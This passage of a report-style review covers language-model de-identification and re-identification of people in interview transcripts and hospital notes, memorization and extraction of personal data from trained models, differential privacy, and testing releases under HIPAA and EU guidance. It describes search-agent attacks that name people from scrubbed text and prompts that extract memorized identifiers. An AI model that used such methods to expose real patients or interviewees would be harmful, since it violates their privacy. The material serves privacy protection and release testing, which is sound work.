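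The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, in which an earlier attack had found a specific person or a small group such as a paper's authors. To measure usefulness, they paired every fact about the interviewee, such as a job or specialty, with every fact from the same interview about how that person used AI. A pair counted as kept only if a model could recover both facts from the rewritten text.

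The middle column below gives the range across three attackers with web search: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | People identified, of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (entity masking) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with the eight attributes only (GPT-4.1) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
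| AURA with clues from search (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The last method offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal, but at this setting the output retained nothing useful. Presidio, by contrast, kept nearly everything, including enough for one attacker to identify 40 of the 53 people.

The search agent's clues account for most of AURA's protection. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA was about as safe as Staab's loop and kept slightly more of the fact pairs. The Qwen version in the table is an open model that a data holder can run locally, but a different model with web search collected its clues.

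The information lost in AURA's rewriting was mostly about the people themselves. The Qwen version kept 97.5% of the facts about how they used AI but only 75.0% of the facts about who they were. A researcher could still study what people do with AI, but would find it harder to compare chemists with biologists, for example. Human readers also compared rewritten passages with the originals and judged that about 13% introduced false information.

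Nobody has confirmed the identities of these 53 people. With one version of AURA, Gemini 3 Flash identified none of them, but the sample is so small that the true identification rate could still be nearly 7%. Li and colleagues don't claim that the method would protect people against future models.

### Is it the same skill?

Scrubbing a record and identifying the person in it both depend on judging which details are rare. To protect the pilot, a model has to recognize that "harbor pilot" and "crane accident" reveal more than "very tired", and an attacker has to make the same judgment when choosing search terms. These results still don't prove that a model that is good at scrubbing must also be good at identifying people.

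There is good evidence that what a model learns by attacking can help with defense. Wen and Li gave a model the attackers' searches, results and some of their reasoning, and had it mark the passages that revealed people's identities. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to find such passages in new interviews. Training raised the share of its marked text that matched the first model's choices from 20% to 77%. Removing the passages the smaller model marked cut the attackers' average accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for entity masking, though it removed about six times as much text as masking did.

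Larger models are better at guessing personal attributes, and they seem to be better at hiding them too. Staab and colleagues tried five sizes of the Qwen model and found that each larger one gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness. But in this test each model both guessed the attributes and rewrote the text, so the improvement could have come from better guessing or better rewriting.

A small tagger that removes identities well can't necessarily recover them. ClinicalBERT was an excellent scrubber in Zambare and colleagues' test, but it can only label words. It can't run a search, compare two profiles or produce a name. Jiang and colleagues used a similar model as an attacker, but it needed separate training and a patient database.

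The two tasks also have different standards of success. A scrubber gets a perfect score by finding every identifier on a list, even if the list leaves out a clue like the crane accident. An attacker succeeds only if the clues lead to a name outside the text. On the 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42.0% of people with web search and 11.2% without it. The model understood the text equally well both times, so the difference came from being able to look things up.

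An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to separating the skill of attacking from the skill of protecting. They trained one version of their small model only to rewrite text, and another to rewrite, guess attributes and judge usefulness. When neither version received feedback from an attacker, learning to guess attributes did not make the model better at hiding them. GPT-4 inferred 48.4% of attributes from the first version's rewrites and 49.3% from the second's.

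The attacker's guesses became useful when the rewriter received them. With this feedback, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 46.4%, and to 37.9% when the training also took account of the attacker's confidence. *GRASP* (2026) likewise trains one model to guess, rewrite and judge its own work. A general-purpose model can therefore both attack and protect, but its score on one task is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

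### Why the attacker has the easier job

Even if a model were equally good at removing identities and recovering them, the attacker would have an advantage. Suppose a note still contains 10 distinctive details, which form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If one of those combinations fits a single person and appears in a public source, the attacker can find a name. Deleting one detail still leaves 36 pairs and 84 sets of three. The defender has to break up every revealing combination, including those that match web pages the defender has never seen.

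The defender also has to finish before the release, because nobody can improve the masking in copies that other people already have. An attacker can try again years later. After entity masking, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 26.6% of the people in the 143 interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released 15 months later, identified 79.0%. The two models differ in more than age, but a data holder who had tested the masked text with the older one would have badly underestimated the risk.

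The attacker may also have more text later. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tested whether an attacker could match rewritten posts to their author's account. When the attacker had up to 16 posts by the same person, those rewritten by RUPTA were often nearly as easy to match as the originals. A patient with many notes faces the same risk, even if each note looks safe by itself.

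The defender has the advantage of holding the original text and often knowing whom it describes, so he can check whether a guess is right, as RUPTA's privacy evaluator does. The attacker usually can't, and he may settle on the wrong person, which protects the patient but could harm a stranger. In AgentDoxx, when the right name appeared in the search results and a model still chose wrongly, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

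The defender can also withhold a record. If the pilot's note is useful only with her disease, job and accident left in, no rewrite can both keep it useful and hide her identity, so the hospital would do better to leave it out.

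## What scrubbing does for training data

Hospitals and companies often scrub text so they can train a language model on it. The model can memorize whole passages during training, and anyone who can prompt it may be able to extract them. Scrubbing prevents most leaks of names and numbers if it finds most of them. It gives much weaker protection to the rest of what the text says about a patient, and it can't affect what a model has already learned about her from the public web.

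### Three risks

Suppose a hospital trains a model on notes about the harbor pilot, Ellen Marsh.

| Risk | Example | Effect of scrubbing the notes |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an identifier that the scrubber missed | It writes "Ms. Marsh" and her phone number | Large, if the scrubber misses little |
| The model reveals facts about a patient whose name is gone | Given "harbor pilot, Fabry disease, crane accident", it adds her history of heavy drinking | Limited |
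| The model knows public facts that identify someone in another record | It learned from a news story that a crane injured Ellen Marsh, and names her when it reads a scrubbed note | None |

A model trained on perfectly scrubbed notes can't learn from them that Ellen Marsh drinks, because her name and her drinking never appear together. But someone who knows about her accident could describe it in a prompt and get the model to add that the patient drinks.

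Scrubbing hospital notes doesn't remove the public facts that a model learns from other training text. These facts let some models in Wen and Li's test name interviewees without searching the web.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized training text or facts if it has stored them in its parameters, and extraction means getting them out with prompts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

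Researchers tested the GPT-Neo family, open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the models' training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model correctly continued it for 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 127 characters. The largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

Larger models, more repetition in the training data and longer prompts all made extraction more likely. In a sample weighted toward repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

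Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it in training. To account for this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization.

The same problem arises with personal data, because a model can easily invent an email address that looks real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes a test in which researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, with a blank email header 5,000 times. The output included 374 different addresses that the researchers found in the Enron emails the model had trained on. Newer commercial models refuse many requests for training text, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that text can still be extracted from some of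 them.

A model's size also limits how much it can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) models total memorization as the smaller of the model's capacity and the information in its training data. It puts capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Ten thousand hospital records of 10,000 characters each contain about 0.1 gigabytes of text. A model that has already trained on the web has used much of its capacity, but a hospital still can't assume its notes contain too much text for the model to memorize.

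### From clinical BERT to the Yale records

Early evidence from medicine was reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) filled the blanks in notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database with invented names and trained BERT on the notes. They gave the model sentences like "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" and ranked diagnoses by how well they fitted the blank.

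Across 27,906 patients, the standard version of the model scored an AUC of 0.61 at separating the diagnoses a patient had from those the patient did not have. A ranking of diagnoses by how common they were, which ignored the patient's name, scored 0.93. The model did no better even when the researchers put the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes.

Only 0.3% of sentences in the original notes contained a patient's last name, so the model had little chance to connect names with diagnoses. BERT was also designed to fill in missing words rather than write long passages. The result therefore gives little reassurance about the generative models that hospitals use now.

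Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct-8B (trained it further) on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, with the identifiers left in, to make it better at diagnosis. Its first guess at the diagnosis was then right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%. But across 10,000 outputs, it also reproduced 3,192 identifiers from the records: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

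Stopping training early enough to avoid most of the memorization would have made the model less accurate. In a related model, memorization had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

A model can also memorize names that it has no reason to output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first character, and counted how often it completed the name correctly:

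| Model | Correct before training on the notes | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 |

The counts in the first column can't come from memorizing these notes, because the models hadn't yet been trained on them. Larger models were better at guessing names from the context and the first letter. Training raised the count for the small models and lowered it for the two largest. Even where the count rose from 25 to 91, it included only 15 different names both before and after training, so the model mostly repeated a few names more often.

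Repetition also mattered less than in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. How often a name occurred in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's frequency matters less than its context and whether it helps with the task.

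Their attack needs the text just before a name, and a scrubbed release contains that text for every blank. A hospital that shares scrubbed notes should therefore not also share a model trained on the originals.

### Removing one address can expose another

Scrubbing before training can protect even the identifiers it misses. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, once each. They made ten versions of the text, containing from 10% to 100% of the addresses, fine-tuned a GPT-2-XL model on each, and gave every model the same 25,000 prompts.

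Halving the number of addresses in the training text cut the number the model revealed by 80%, from 283 to 57. Addresses in both the full and halved versions were also less likely to be revealed when the text contained fewer others. For the 10% of addresses that were in every version, adding all the rest increased extraction more than sevenfold.

Removing only the addresses known to leak worked less well. The researchers deleted every address that a model had revealed, trained it again from the same starting point, and repeated the prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds, and other prompts might still have worked. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect.

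The first model could already predict the newly exposed addresses easily, so they were probably close to leaking from the start. For a hospital, this favors thorough scrubbing before training over deleting names one by one as people find them in a model's output.

Later training can also make an address extractable when the model seemed not to have memorized it. In some of Borkar and colleagues' tests, up to a third of the memorized addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text. The usual trigger was text containing similar names. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training, only 10 of 177 such addresses became extractable.

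Later training can make a model leak more memorized personal data even when the new text contains none. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models to answer obscure factual questions, rewarding correct answers. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out any address that someone could guess from the employee's name. With up to ten attempts per person, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 31 correct addresses before the training and 74 after it. The training didn't include the addresses, so the models must have memorized them earlier.

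Better guessing doesn't explain the increase, because the correct answers never included any of the 100 invented addresses the researchers used as a check. DeepSeek also didn't become more willing to answer, since it refused 8.78% of requests both times. A developer who tests for leaks before the last stage of training could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. The increase was largest in the largest model, but the three models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

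### Facts that remain after the names are gone

A model can memorize scrubbed text too. The Yale study by Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on MIMIC-III notes, which contain no real names. Given the start of a passage, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the notes 15.3% of the time. Llama 2, a general model used for comparison, did so 0.1% of the time.

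Much of the memorized text could be standard wording. The researchers examined 400 passages that another medical model had memorized from clinical guidelines, and 192 were copies of the same disclaimer. Such text is harmless when a model reproduces it, though an unusual patient's history might not be.

To find out what a scrubber would leave behind in the Yale records, the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the originals. They found 98 sensitive details that the standard definition of PHI doesn't cover. Nineteen concerned alcohol, tobacco or drug use. Others were fairly harmless by themselves, such as 32 statements about which relative had described the patient's medical history.

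They also counted 30 details as PHI that their detection tool had missed. But 23 of these were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows a hospital to keep. The other 98 details are better evidence that scrubbing isn't enough, because even a perfect scrubber working from the list would have left them in.

How much of this an attacker can get depends on what he already knows. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model that had learned from de-identified hospital records in the form of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. They gave it part of a patient's record, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and measured how well it predicted that diagnosis:

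| Sensitive diagnosis | AUC from age alone | AUC from the first 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age would learn almost nothing. An attacker who has 50 codes from her record would learn more, but would already know a great deal about her.

These scores reflect both memorization and ordinary medical inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when given little information beyond a history of falls. The researchers treated that prediction as suspicious, although falls are common among heavy drinkers.

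One proposed test is to change a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and query the model again. If the prediction disappears, the model may have memorized one patient's record. This test can raise false alarms because many conditions vary with age. A more informative test compared the model's confidence for 10,000 patients whose records were in the training data with its confidence for others whose records were not. The two groups didn't differ significantly, so the model had probably learned mostly general patterns. Patients with rare diseases could still be exceptions, and an average over thousands of people might not reveal them.

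### What developers filter from the web

Hospital notes are a small part of a large model's training text. Most of it comes from the web, which developers also filter. Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) briefly describes the filtering for the company's Gemma models, which removes "certain personal information or other sensitive data" along with unsafe text. The report doesn't list the types of information or give the filter's recall.

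Google reports how much the finished models memorize. It took about a million passages from the training data, gave each model 50 tokens from each passage, and checked whether the model's next 50 matched the original exactly or nearly. Every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some text, though newer ones had memorized less. The test counts all copied text equally, whether it is a software license or a home address. It wouldn't detect a model that states a fact about someone in new words.

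*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit of DataComp CommonPool, shows how much filtering can miss. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its creators had run a face detector so that the download program would blur faces by default. In their own tests, the detector found 90.5% of faces. They also warned users that the collection very likely contained sensitive data.

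Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection and searched it for personal documents. They found credit cards, passports, driver's licenses, and 168 résumés of people whom they could match to an online profile or news story. That count implies at least 136,000 such résumés in the full collection. They also estimated that the face detector had missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

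A résumé contains a name, employers, cities and dates, the details an attacker needs to recognize someone in a scrubbed record. The résumés in CommonPool were images, so a filter that reads only captions would miss them. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one website, and such duplication makes a model more likely to memorize them.

Even a perfect filter for private data would leave public facts in the training data. The audited sample contained about 113,000 images whose captions or visible text named a celebrity. Few developers would want to remove public facts, because people expect a model to name the president correctly. The same kind of fact helps a model identify a professor from a description of her research.

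### Differential privacy

Scrubbing requires someone to decide which details are identifying. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains, so it would cover a detail such as a crane accident as well as a pilot's name.

Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are the same except that one of them includes the pilot's record. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results, such as all models that would complete a certain prompt with her diagnosis. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

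P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including her record can therefore multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose that, without her record, the chance of a certain revealing result is one in a million:

| ε | Largest possible factor, e^ε | Largest possible chance with her record (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|
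| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 3 in a thousand |

These are upper limits, and the real effect of one record is usually far smaller. But the limit at ε = 8 is too loose to give much assurance by itself.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each step, the program caps every example's influence and adds random noise to the examples' combined contribution. The noise hides what any single example contributed, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

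*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains two useful properties of differential privacy. Privacy losses add up when someone analyzes the same data repeatedly, so two runs with ε = 1 together have an ε of at most 2. Further processing of the result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning facts about people in general and applying them to the pilot, for example by inferring her age from her hot flashes. Carlini and colleagues point out that it also doesn't stop a model from memorizing text that occurs many times.

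### One sequence is not one person

The guarantee protects whatever unit D and D′ differ by. That unit can be a patient, a document or a short piece of text, and the same ε gives very different protection in each case.

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many web pages. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit.

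If a person's data fills k sequences, the limit on its combined effect is e^(kε), and δ also grows. If the program sampled a short page about the pilot seven times, kε would be 14, and the limit would rise from a factor of 7.4 to about 1.2 million. If ten different news stories described her accident, the guarantee would place practically no limit on their combined effect.

A hospital could choose the patient as its unit, because its records have patient numbers. It would then have to cap the combined influence of all of a patient's notes, which usually requires more noise, or more patients to keep the same accuracy. A developer that collects text from the web rarely knows which pages describe the same person. Even a hospital can't perfectly group everything written about one person, since the pilot may also appear in her husband's notes.

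Google found no memorization in VaultGemma with its test of a million passages. The loss of ability was substantial. The table compares its scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and an older, slightly larger OpenAI model:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
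| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers describe VaultGemma's performance as roughly equal to that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. The drop on TriviaQA is still expected, because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. A model that knows less trivia should also be worse at recognizing obscure people, but Google didn't test this.

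### Private fine-tuning

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. It can then apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which protects its own notes. The VaultGemma team warns that this doesn't erase personal data the model memorized earlier from the web.

Szep and colleagues tried this on their German discharge summaries with ε between 2 and 8. It reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method they compared. The measure counts any name from the notes that the model produces, even in the wrong place. Llama 3.2 1B produced 719 different names from the notes before it was trained on any of them, so the measure also counts names that the model didn't learn from the notes. The results also varied widely between training runs, and the private models sometimes produced repetitive text.

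The alternatives are applied after ordinary fine-tuning. In one, the researchers trained the model to prefer a passage with the names masked over the same passage with the names left in. In another, they trained the model to give less weight to particular names. Both methods were more stable than private fine-tuning and gave better protection when an attacker sampled many answers to the same prompt.

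But neither defense has a mathematical guarantee, and both may only make a model less likely to output names it still stores. Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment is a reason for caution, because harmless later training brought back addresses that models had rarely revealed. Neither study tested whether such training would undo these defenses.

### Noise in the notes themselves

Another approach adds the noise to the words of a note, so that the hospital can share the altered text. A program randomly changes the numbers in each word's embedding, then replaces the word with one whose embedding is close to the result. "Flashes" might become "flushes" with a little noise and "lamps" with a lot.

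Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested two versions of this on 102 notes from intensive care patients. They used values of ε from 8 to 1,024, and tried adding the noise to the original notes or to notes that a tagger or a language model had already masked. Then they trained a program on the altered notes to do two jobs: tell drugs from disorders, and tell whether a drug had caused a disorder or a doctor had prescribed it as treatment. The table shows the F1 scores on unaltered notes, using the best result at any noise level:

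| Training notes | Drug or disorder | Cause or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masked by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Masked by a tagger | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Noise only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Masked by a tagger, then noise | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Masked by a language model, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

With little noise, one version left up to 76% of the identifying text in place when applied to the original notes. Only masking with a language model and then adding noise kept that share below 10%, so Miranda and colleagues recommend that combination.

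In their own tests, masking with a language model alone left the notes about as useful as the originals, while adding noise roughly halved both scores. The noise also covered many identifiers that the language model had missed. GPT-4o found only 65% of the identifiers, and the DeepSeek model combined with noise found 57%, both far below what prompted models achieved on the Oxford and Texas notes. A hospital with a better detector would probably gain less from the noise and lose just as much usefulness.

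The formal guarantee doesn't make up for this, because the best scores came with ε at 256 or more, and the researchers acknowledge that the theoretical protection weakens above about 10. At ε = 8, so few usable examples remained that they couldn't train a program for the second job. The method adds noise to individual words, so its ε isn't comparable with VaultGemma's.

The scores are not very reliable. Sixteen of the 48 results for telling drugs from disorders in noisy notes were exactly 0.1854, which suggests that the program had learned nothing and gave the same answer every time. With only 102 notes, small differences between the methods mean little. The large gap between masked and noisy notes is more reliable.

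### Synthetic records

A hospital could also train a model on its records, keep the model private, and release only synthetic records it writes. These would describe invented patients, so there would be no names to scrub. But if the model has memorized parts of real records, it may copy them into the synthetic ones. The model trained on the Yale records reproduced real names and dates, so it would be a poor choice for this.

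Private training would solve much of this problem. Nothing done with a private model's output can weaken the guarantee, so the same limit would apply to any number of synthetic records the model wrote. The choice of unit would still matter, because a guarantee for each note would not fully protect a patient with 50 notes.

A test by Tonekaboni and colleagues gives some idea of how close generated records come to real ones, though the model they tested, EHRMamba2, didn't have this kind of privacy. They had it continue the records of about 3,000 patients from its training data by 100 codes each, then compared the continuations with what had really happened. The more of a patient's record they supplied, the closer the match. The closest matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, which reveal little about anyone.

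The model also produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the real data. That may protect patients with unusual conditions, but it makes the records less useful for studying those conditions. Synthetic records from the pilot's hospital might include many ordinary blood tests but hardly any cases of Fabry disease.

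## Testing a dataset before release, and what the law asks

Before a hospital releases scrubbed notes, it can try to re-identify the patients and count how many it identifies. The result applies only to the attacker it simulated, and a small test that identifies no one proves very little. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method doesn't require a test. European law gives more weight to what an attacker could do. In September 2026, Italy's regulator fined a company €7 million over a patient database that its own assessments had rated low-risk.

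### Choosing the attacker

The hospital first has to decide whom it is worried about and what that person already knows. The EDPB's draft guidelines list possible attackers, including neighbors, rogue employees, investigative journalists, unethical companies and criminals. Three kinds of attacker would be worth testing on the harbor pilot's note:

| Attacker | What the attacker already has | Task for the model |
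|---|---|---|
| A colleague at the port | The pilot's name and the month of her accident | Find her record among all the notes |
| A data broker | A list of names with ages, addresses and jobs | Match the notes to the list |
| A stranger with a search agent | Only the notes | Name as many patients as possible |

The colleague is the greatest danger to the pilot, but the other two could expose more people. The hospital should report a separate success rate for each of the three.

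A test before release shouldn't leave out an attacker just because they seem to have no motive. The EDPB points out that motives are hard to establish and can change, and that someone may identify a person by accident. It also cites *OC v Commission*, in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Because press releases are meant for journalists, the court considered what an investigative journalist could find out, not just what an average reader could.

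The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses an imaginary attacker called the "motivated intruder", who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify somebody in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The regulator doesn't assume that the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking, or would commit a crime.

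Language models make this intruder much more capable without changing the definition. Ko and colleagues' agents, for example, reran the Netflix attack from instructions in plain English. Testing a dataset with an afternoon of web searches would no longer be enough.

### Counting exposed patients

The next step is to look for missed identifiers and count both the missed words and the patients they expose. The hospital knows every patient's real name, address and record number, so an ordinary program can search the scrubbed notes for them. This finds exact copies but not nicknames, misspellings or the names of relatives. To find those, reviewers have to read the complete files of a random sample of patients.

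Synthetic notes need the same check, even if they come from a model with a privacy guarantee. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a standard collection of clinical notes and searched the models' output for protected health information. At the strictest setting, ε = 1, leaked identifiers affected 27 of 1,304 notes (about 2%) in one test. Leakage was higher without differential privacy, but it didn't consistently rise as they loosened ε from 1 to 8.

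They conclude that much of the leakage comes from fine-tuning itself. Some may also be coincidence, like the names that Szep and colleagues' models produced before training. Whatever the cause, a hospital couldn't release such notes under Safe Harbor without removing the identifiers.

### Attacking the scrubbed text

Even if a hospital finds no missed identifiers, someone might still be able to recognize a patient from the rest of the note. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this risk directly. It used records of 21,311 heart failure patients in New York, masked the notes with three scrubbers, and trained an attacker model to match each masked note to a patient's profile, which listed details such as sex, birth date, address and record number.

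The attacker consisted of two small language models, one that embedded notes and one that embedded profiles. Training brought each note's embedding close to that of the right patient's profile. The attacker then picked the profile with the closest embedding for each new note.

ClinicalBERT was the best scrubber. With almost nothing masked, the attacker identified about 90% of patients. That fell to about 40% when ClinicalBERT masked 5% of the text, and to just over 9% when it masked more than 20%. The test set contained about 3,200 people, or 15% of the patients, so a random guess would be right about 0.03% of the time.

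About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In one case, no other patient in the database had the same age, sex and city. But Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove cities, so that match relied partly on an identifier the masking had missed.

The 9% figure doesn't apply to ordinary notes, because the researchers chose notes whose opening text contained many of the details in the profiles, to give the attacker enough information. When they had used each patient's first note, accuracy was only 5%, apparently before any masking. The attacker also had a profile for every patient.

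About half of the lightly masked notes that the attacker matched to the wrong patient still contained details, such as an address or record number, that a simple text search could have used. A low score from such an attacker would therefore be weak evidence that a release is safe.

Morris and colleagues suggest using the attack to decide how much to mask. A hospital that wants fewer than 1% of patients to be identifiable would mask more text until the attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of them. In their data, this would mean masking more than 20% of the text. Their comparison of the three scrubbers is less useful, because one was built for Dutch and another, Philter, gives no confidence scores. They therefore masked what Philter found in random order.

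A hospital running the test now should use a current model and run it twice, once with web search and once without. If the model identifies patients only when it can search, the danger comes from what is on the web. If it succeeds without searching, the clues are in the note itself or in what the model learned during training.

### What to compare the result with

Suppose the attack identifies 2% of patients from their scrubbed notes. It has found little if random guessing would identify 1%, but the notes still reveal a good deal if guessing would identify only 0.01%.

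The hospital should also run the same attack on the original notes. If the model names 90% of patients from those, a fall to 2% on the scrubbed notes shows that scrubbing removed most of the information it was using. If it names only 5% of patients from notes that include their full names, the attack is too weak to test the scrubber.

The EDPB describes another comparison, for attacks that infer facts about a person. The tester removes that person's record from a copy of the release and tries the inference again. Suppose a model infers from the released notes that the pilot has high blood pressure. If it infers this equally well without her note, the inference comes from general patterns among people like her. If the inference works only when her note is included, the release has revealed her condition.

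### Checking guesses without exposing anyone

The hospital can check guesses against the original notes, but whoever runs the attack should not see the real names. A separate scorer can compare the guesses with those names, report only the totals, and then delete the guesses. The wrong guesses need deleting too, because they connect real people with illnesses they may not have.

Web search is harder to test safely, since every query sends details about a patient to a search company. The hospital could limit this part of the test to patients who agree to it. It could also let the agent search a stored copy of local news, which would keep queries inside the hospital but miss anything published elsewhere. Synthetic interviews like Wen and Li's avoid the problem, but the public figures in them are easier to find than most patients.

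To check for missed identifiers, the hospital can add notes about invented patients and see whether the scrubber catches their names. The notes should include unusual names and local abbreviations, because common names alone would make the test too easy. Sarkar and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which other researchers put phrases containing invented private information into a model's training data. An ordinary model reproduced four of the five phrases, while a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 4 reproduced none, even after 100 repetitions.

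### What zero successes proves

Suppose the hospital attacks the notes of 300 randomly chosen patients and identifies nobody. If the true share of identifiable patients is p, the chance of this result among n patients is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 patients, the limit is about 1%.

| Patients tested, none identified | Highest rate still plausible | Patients exposed at that rate, in a release of 100,000 |
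|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number may be much lower. But the calculation treats each patient as one independent trial, so 300 notes from 60 patients count as a sample of 60. It also covers only the attack the hospital tried.

A random sample will probably miss the patients at greatest risk. If 10 of the 100,000 have stories as distinctive as the pilot's, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. The hospital should also pick out the most unusual records, such as those with rare jobs or accidents reported in the news, and try to re-identify all of them. It should report that result separately, because it doesn't measure the risk to the average patient.

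The test also needs to be repeated. The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice, and its draft recommends a safety margin because attackers will become more capable.

### A failed test under US law

HHS's narrow reading of "actual knowledge" lets a hospital use Safe Harbor even if it has read that language models can identify people. But if the hospital runs its own test and recovers the pilot's name from her scrubbed note, it would struggle to claim it didn't know the note identifies her. It would then have to edit the note further or leave it out. A hospital that never tests doesn't gain this knowledge, so the rule gives cautious hospitals more duties than careless ones.

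Jiang and colleagues argue more broadly that Safe Harbor treats the removal of 18 kinds of identifier as a stand-in for anonymity, and that this stand-in becomes less reliable as models improve. They also argue that statistics can't determine how much risk is acceptable, particularly when patients don't know that a model might identify them.

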